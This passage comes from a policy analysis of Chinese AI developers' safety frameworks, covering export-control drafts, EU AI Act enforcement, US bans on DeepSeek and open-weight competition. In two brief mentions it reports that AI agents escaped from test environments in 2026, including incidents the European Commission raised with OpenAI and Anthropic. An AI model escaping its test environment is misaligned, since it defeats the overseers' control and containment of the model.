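The most direct evidence about the companies' attitudes comes from conversations at the Shanghai conference. Graylin came away believing that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. The laboratories gave little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse and almost none to loss of control, although some safety institutes were starting to work on it.

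This is what one would expect if state expectations explained the missing frameworks. A company that sees safety as compliance will do only what the rules require. The rules did not require published thresholds for severe risks, so such a company would not write any.

These accounts are limited evidence. The speakers are anonymous, Graylin does not say how many he met or which companies they worked for, and they may have been repeating a common complaint rather than describing their own employers. Several argued that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have an interest in saying so. A chip shortage also can't explain why a company has not written down a threshold, since doing so takes almost no computing power.

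Triolo attended the same conference and was struck more by change. He thought Xi Jinping's remarks on safety there were groundbreaking and that Chinese thinking was beginning to move beyond public safety and social stability. Xi had called for AI to "always remain under human control". The two accounts are compatible because Triolo's evidence is mainly about state leaders, institutes and state-backed laboratories, while Graylin's is about companies. Together they suggest that the companies were behind the state's experts.

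If companies simply did whatever officials wanted, two years of official warnings about loss of control and CAICT's explicit recommendation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in early 2025 should have had more effect. The companies seem to have distinguished between rules backed by penalties and official advice.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries asked for comments until 15 November.

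The ban would cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, according to the ministry's answers to journalists, which IT之家 published in full. Licences would apply to AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ministry said attack tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and could endanger China and the rest of the world if malicious groups obtained them. According to Chan, the draft would also ban exports of agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence.

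Licences would also cover the core technology of the largest or strongest language models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, gives three alternative thresholds:

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training with at least 10^26 computing operations | None by available estimates; the largest used about a fifth of that |
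| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| "Global leading" ability, meaning a top-ten place in public evaluations | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the parameter and ranking thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. Under that reading, the draft would cover far fewer models.

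These thresholds have legal consequences, but they have little in common with those in a frontier safety framework, because size and rank are poor measures of danger. A small model that excelled at designing attacks could fall below all of them, while a huge model that was bad at hacking would need a licence. Safety performance is itself one of the rankings that could make a model "global leading", so an excellent safety score might bring a model under the licence rules. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as primarily a way to protect intellectual property, and those on cyber tools as primarily about state security.

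The draft also places few restrictions on open weights. It would exempt technology that is already public, and a company that wants to open-source a covered model would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. Selling access through an API would not count as exporting the model's technology. Installing a covered model on servers abroad for a customer would count, but the licence would be automatic if the servers belonged to the Chinese provider. So if the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, it would not by itself stop a company from publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3, unless officials judged that the ban on attack tools covered the model.

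One part took effect at once, requiring companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies while the ministries finish the list. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report did not name any models. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, the day after the rule began, so registration could hardly have involved a long safety review. The questions ChinaTalk lists from the form cover the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy, but not dangerous-capability evaluations.

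In early November, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Ding and Anderson quote no details of the standards, but they report that an official spoke of building security into the development process. That description fits filtering training data better than adding a filter to a finished chatbot.

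### Testing the timing

If state pressure explains the safeguards that companies announced that autumn, the pressure should have come first. The order of events mostly fits:

| Date in 2026 | State | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July | Press reports that officials are considering export controls on advanced models | |
| August | | Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3 for a safety review |
| 14 September | TC260 publishes version 3.0 | |
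| 16 October | Draft export controls | |
| 24 October | | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with filtered training |
| Early November | Planning agency promises new standards | Tencent launches Hy4 with filtered training (4 November) |
| 15 November | Consultation on the draft ends | |
| 16 November | | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max and keeps the weights |
| 3 December | | DeepSeek publishes its release policy |

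Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced similar measures within 24 days of one another, so they probably did not act independently. The measures also fit the draft. Tencent removed material on exploits, which is closest to what the ministry wanted to ban, but kept training on finding flaws, which is closest to what the ministry wanted to license.

However, the draft itself came too late to cause Moonshot's filter. The company launched its model eight days later, which is too little time to filter the training data, train the model and test the result. Tencent launched 19 days after the draft, which also left little time to change a large model's training. Alibaba had a month, and DeepSeek had nearly seven weeks, which is enough time to write a policy.

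The companies could have known about the draft well before the public did, since the ministry said it had consulted the main ones before publishing it. Graylin notes that the July press reports followed earlier meetings between officials and large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most capable models. But laboratory leaders told him in July that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin suggests that the laboratories might not yet have known, that officials might have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned controls might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft fits the last explanation best, because it provides automatic licences for open-source releases.

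The possibility of private warnings makes state influence more plausible but harder to test, because such warnings could explain a company's action on almost any date. Z.ai's August review came before the draft and the planning agency's statement, which seems to count against state influence. But it came after the July reports, so Z.ai could have been responding to private meetings. Without a record of what officials told Z.ai, its review is better treated as weak evidence that a company could act before a formal proposal.

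Other developments around the same time could also explain the companies' measures. Several models had broken out of test environments that summer, and China's state security minister had warned about the cyber abilities of American models. Chinese models had also become much better at hacking, so every developer faced the same new problem at about the same time. After Moonshot announced a filter, Tencent and Alibaba may have wanted to avoid looking less careful. Ding and Anderson date the companies' measures after the government's signals, but they quote no company that gives the draft as its reason.

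State influence explains Alibaba's and DeepSeek's decisions less well. The export draft did not require Alibaba to withhold its weights, and would have given it an automatic licence to publish them. DeepSeek's policy covers much more than the attack tools in the draft. Neither the draft nor the planning agency's statement, as reported, would require a company to publish its own rules for releasing weights. The government's signals probably made all these decisions easier, and may have hurried some of them. They explain the removal of hacking material much better than they explain DeepSeek's decision to write down a general rule.

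### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that a missing framework matters less in China because companies there have legal duties. American companies can loosen their own frameworks, and several have, but a Chinese developer cannot change the Interim Measures. A developer whose chatbot fails the assessment can't lawfully offer it to the public, while an American company that breaks its own framework may suffer only bad publicity.

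Chinese regulation is a strong reason to judge companies by more than their published documents. On the subjects the law covers, a legal duty is worth more than a voluntary one. Taking these duties into account also gives a fairer picture than claiming that Chinese companies have no safety obligations. The draft standard on agents shows that Chinese officials are willing to extend such duties beyond content, and a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

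But the duties do not cover the same risks. The filing procedure tests the output a service gives people in China, and exempts weights that a developer only publishes for others. TC260's framework covers weapons and loss of control but has no legal force. The draft export controls would have legal force, but they would sort models by size, rank and type of technology, without requiring tests of what each model could help an attacker do. None of the three legally requires a developer to stop at a stated level of danger.

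The public also learns less from the Chinese requirements. Companies file their results with the CAC confidentially, so outsiders can see that the regulator accepted a service but not how narrowly it passed. Confidential supervision can work if the regulator is competent and asks the right questions, and some dangerous details should stay secret. But foreign users of Chinese open weights have no say in this supervision and cannot see its findings.

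A company can have legal duties and a voluntary framework at the same time. DeepSeek has been subject to Chinese content rules throughout and now has a framework as well. For the other companies, the legal test leaves out risks that a framework can cover. A chatbot that gave unacceptable answers to 11 per cent of the sampled questions would fail TC260's 2024 test and could not properly launch in China. The test had no pass mark for whether the same model would enable a novice to break into a company's network.

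## Reputation abroad, foreign law and open-weight competition as explanations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frontier safety frameworks when no law required them, so they presumably expected some benefit. Chinese developers may have expected less benefit, because foreign customers chose their models, and foreign governments distrusted them, for reasons unrelated to such frameworks. They may also have had more to lose, since most of them compete by giving away their model weights, and a framework could oblige them to stop. Since August 2026 they have also had to consider European law, which punishes developers that neglect severe risks.

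### Who rewards a published framework

Business customers could reward developers for having a safety framework by paying for it, but they seem to have chosen Chinese models for other reasons. According to Stanford HAI's issue brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, performance and openness are among the main things people consider when choosing a model. Exame reports that companies adopted Chinese models partly because they could run them on their own infrastructure. In China, schools, hospitals and courts were using R1 within two months of its release (Cao, 2025, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*).

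A safety framework mainly protects people other than the customer, such as a hacker's victims, so customers have little reason to pay extra for one. This is true of American models too, but a customer who runs downloaded weights also has to supply its own safeguards, so it depends less on the developer's later conduct than a customer of a hosted service does.

Safety researchers and journalists care more. When DeepSeek released V3.2 without reporting any safety tests, Transformer called this extremely irresponsible if the company had run none. It argued that the lack of reported tests strengthened the case for American chip export controls and gave American companies an argument for cutting corners. Export controls are a serious penalty, but they affect every Chinese developer that wants American chips. One company's framework would do little to lift them, so each company could leave building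 trust to the others.

Staying silent did companies little direct harm. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the AI Safety Index survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral, although the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the index, gave companies credit for replying. The consequence for DeepSeek was a low grade, while R1 had made it famous despite being released with no published dangerous-capability tests. Christakis and Raj (2026) recall in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, and that Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one trading session.

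Scientists may have had more influence. DeepSeek's most detailed safety information before its December 2026 policy accompanied a paper in *Nature*, a journal whose reviewers can ask for more evidence. That suggests the company disclosed more when it wanted a particular audience's approval.

Evidence is scarcest on pressure from staff. Employees who worry about severe risks can press a company to publish its safety rules, or leave for one that has published its own. The Future of Life Institute found no whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear about such pressure even if it existed.

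By the end of 2026 the companies DeepSeek wanted to be compared with were talking about safety much more. Liu notes that on 18 November OpenAI described its safety measures for the whole life of a model and said it had paused some internal training. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek published its policy three days after Amodei's proposal. It must have begun writing it earlier, but a company that wanted to be recognized as a leading laboratory had more reason to publish a framework that winter than in January 2025.

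### The American order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary signed an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them. The department made the order public on 19 October (MeriTalk, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*). It also covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). It does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules, and people can still download and run DeepSeek privately (TechRadar, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

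The department gave several reasons, and a frontier safety framework would answer few of them:

| Reason given for the order | Would a framework help? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps users' data in China, where the state has wide access to companies' systems | No |
| DeepSeek collects personal information and may track users | No |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws | No, this is ordinary software security |
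| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | A little, if it required outside testing |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Only for severe harms |

Distrust based on Chinese law is the hardest to remove, because DeepSeek cannot change that law. Some American distrust also came before anyone had time to study the company's safety practices. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek in January 2025, the month R1 came out. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had their own restrictions before the order banning it from government agency systems became public.

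Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answered the index's survey, but American agencies still treated it like its rivals. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training on the models' output. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Z.ai's greater openness about safety had no visible effect on this dispute, which was about intellectual property.

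The order is good evidence that DeepSeek could not have won over the American government with a framework. It is weaker evidence that a framework would have failed to persuade private buyers, or governments in Europe and Asia that have fewer security disputes with China. The order was signed in July 2026, so it cannot explain why companies published no frameworks in 2024 and 2025, although it is consistent with the distrust they already faced.

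### What the EU asks of the largest models

European Union law gives developers a stronger incentive than reputation does. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Arab48, every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The law firm BCLP says they must also notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

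Developers that publish their models' weights still have these extra duties. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the documentation only if they pose no systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. R1 has a grace period because it came out before August 2025, but V3.2 and the V4 models came out later and would have none.

Some Chinese models probably exceed the amount of training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest used about twice that amount. DeepSeek is known for training cheaply, but a model below the threshold may still be covered, because the Commission can also designate models with an equivalent impact, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out when discussing DeepSeek.

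Developers can show that they comply with European law by following the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers risk assessment, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The law therefore gives the largest developers a reason to write something close to a frontier safety framework.

However, they may not have to publish all of it. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, in which an imaginary developer publishes summaries of its framework and model reports "as necessary". A Chinese developer could satisfy the AI Office with a document that it never makes public.

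It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has signed the Code. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories, but the Commission's list includes others. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no Chinese signatory, though one would have been worth mentioning. Signing is optional, and companies that have not signed must still obey the Act.

The EU can fine developers with inadequate safety measures up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In extreme cases the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. These powers are weaker against open-weight models, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. A Chinese company with little European revenue might also leave the market rather than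 change its release policy.

### The Commission's requests to Chinese companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data, and asked about those summaries and copyright.

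Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung. The Commission has not named them. The reports also differ on what the Chinese companies had to answer. Arab48 says the replies from the more than 30 companies were about safety and security, whereas Mondaq says the large group received the copyright questions. If the Chinese companies received only those, they had to explain their training data but not how they would handle a dangerous model.

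In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In the same interview, Virkkunen said the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models.

DeepSeek's behaviour that autumn fits this pressure fairly well. The assessment it had commissioned from Concordia AI appeared less than three months after the first requests. DeepSeek's policy followed eight days later and used the Code's four headings and its term "systemic risk". DeepSeek also called the document a summary, which is what METR's hypothetical developer would publish.

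None of this proves that DeepSeek was responding to European law. Neither Liu nor IT之家 reports that the policy mentions it. According to IT之家, DeepSeek's stated reason is research suggesting that the most advanced models may already be able to cause harm on a systemic scale. Actualno reports that DeepSeek bases its red lines partly on international discussion, which could include the Code but is not a legal duty. Chinese officials were also calling for outside verification at the time, and DeepSeek may not have received a safety request.

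The European duties applied from August 2025, but no leading Chinese developer published a framework in the following twelve months, before enforcement began. If European law influenced DeepSeek, it did so once the Commission could impose fines. Western companies may also have been responding to law, since the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

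Developers also have a legal reason to say less. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A developer that publishes a threshold and then reports that its model is close to it gives regulators a reason to intervene. It can avoid this by not defining "too dangerous", at least until a regulator asks for a definition.

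### Why a release limit costs an open-weight developer more

Foreign distrust makes open weights more valuable to a Chinese company, because a bank that will not send its data to Hangzhou can still run a DeepSeek model on its own servers. R1's MIT License also let cloud providers sell access without involving DeepSeek, according to Inc. Russia, which lists openness among the company's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices helped too. Actualno describes Chinese developers as using open releases to catch up, which was a sensible approach for companies with less computing power and less trust abroad.

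By late 2026 the strategy had made Chinese models widely used. On 30 November Yicai, the business news outlet that published Liu's article, reported that Chinese models' weekly call volume was nine times that of foreign models and had been higher for 31 consecutive weeks. Such a large ratio probably comes from platforms where developers can easily switch between models, not from the whole market, because American companies sell much of their access directly. It also measures use, not income, and a week earlier Yicai had written that Chinese models still had to solve the problem of making money.

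A capability threshold restricts an open-weight developer more than it restricts a company that sells only hosted access. If a hosted model becomes too good at hacking, its developer can add filters and identity checks and keep selling access, while an open-weight developer may have to remove the ability or withhold the weights. The threshold would also apply to an open-weight developer's strongest models, which would attract the most users.

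A company might not want to make such a promise alone. Suppose 100 businesses want a model they can download, and two developers have equally good models that are both too dangerous to publish. If both publish, each gets 50 customers. If only one publishes, it gets all 100. If both withhold their weights, each developer's hosted service gets 40 and the other 20 businesses go elsewhere.

| Customers for the first developer | Second developer publishes | Second developer withholds |
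|---|---|---|
| First developer publishes | 50 | 100 |
| First developer withholds | 0 | 40 |

The first developer does better by publishing its weights, whatever the second one does. It would lose 50 or 60 customers if it alone kept a promise to withhold them, but only 10 if both developers did. The real market is more complicated, since models differ and a hosted service earns money that free weights do not, but DeepSeek does risk losing customers to Alibaba's and Moonshot's open models in this way.

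Soon after R1's release, European officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that DeepSeek's success could start a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners on safeguards to release similar small models quickly (*DeepSeek: A Problem or an Opportunity for Europe?*). Something similar happened in the summer of 2025. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, and within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. This does not show that competition was why the two Chinese companies reported no tests, but the omission had no obvious consequences for them.

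The Chinese state also encouraged open release. In March 2025 Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the National People's Congress, said the achievements of companies such as DeepSeek showed that an "innovative, open and sharing approach" was the right choice, Cao reports. An April 2025 brief on a Commerce Ministry website, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025), urged China to make full use of the trend towards open models. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes leaders inviting AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings and pressing local governments to deploy AI faster. Xi Jinping was still calling for people to "encourage open-source" in July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

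A company could reasonably have thought that publishing the conditions under which it would close its models would conflict with this message. But Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders use technology for growth when they feel behind and reassert control when they feel strong. If so, official enthusiasm for open weights should weaken as Chinese models catch up. The Wire China was already suggesting in July 2026 that limits might be necessary.

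### Meta and Mistral

Meta is the clearest evidence that a company can publish both model weights and a safety framework. It issued the first version of its framework in early 2025, while distributing its Llama models for download, and has since expanded it. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI also had a framework when it released the weights of gpt-oss.

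Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it could afford to withhold a model more easily than DeepSeek or Moonshot could, which would help to explain the start-ups' reluctance. But Alibaba and Tencent are also large companies with other sources of income, and they had no known framework either. Alibaba also kept the weights of one flagship, Qwen 3.7 Max, private in May 2026, so open-weight competition cannot explain why it had no published threshold for that model.

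Competition also affects companies that have frameworks. When Meta and its American rivals loosened their pledges to pause, some cited what competitors might do, according to the institute.

Mistral, which had no framework in June 2026, fits the open-weight explanation better. It publishes weights and competes with much richer American rivals, and neither Chinese regulation nor foreign distrust of China applies to it. The Future of Life Institute offers another reason, that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Leaders who think this way would see little point in a threshold, even if it had no downside for them.

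Mistral's case is also a reason not to expect too much of European law. The company had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code, and the Act was its home law, but it had published no safety framework two months before enforcement began. It may have been preparing a document for the AI Office that it did not intend to publish.

The two cases suggest that open-weight competition makes a framework harder to adopt but does not rule one out. Competition may have shaped the content of DeepSeek's policy more than it delayed the policy. Tiers that move with rivals' releases remove much of the competitive disadvantage of acting alone, but also much of the protection.

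### Whether models behind the frontier needed a framework

Another possible reason for Chinese developers to do without a framework was that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. This was a reasonable argument for a while. Even while criticising DeepSeek over V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to cause serious harm. An attacker gains little from a weaker Chinese model if better American ones are already available.

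The gap has since become too small for the argument to be very persuasive. CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an American model only four months older. On some measures the gap was smaller still. The Wire China reported that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for coding websites within a day of its release. Such leaderboards measure useful work rather than danger, so CAISI's estimates are the better guide, but even a lag of four to eight months is short.

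A model that anyone can download is also more dangerous than an equally capable one with restricted access. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the American model Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which matched Fable 5 at finding known software flaws but not at building attacks on them. Fable 5 would have been more useful to someone building attacks, if its safeguards and the government had allowed that use.

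A lag gives a developer time to prepare. If an American model becomes able to run a serious cyberattack in January, a company four to eight months behind can expect to have a similar model between May and September. It can use those months to decide which test result would stop a release, which is easier before its sales staff have a finished model they want to launch. A company that is behind has good reason to report that its current model is below its threshold, but it has to set a threshold first. Magic, a small American start-up, and G42, an Emirati company, were not leading the field either, but both had published frameworks with capability thresholds by December 2025.
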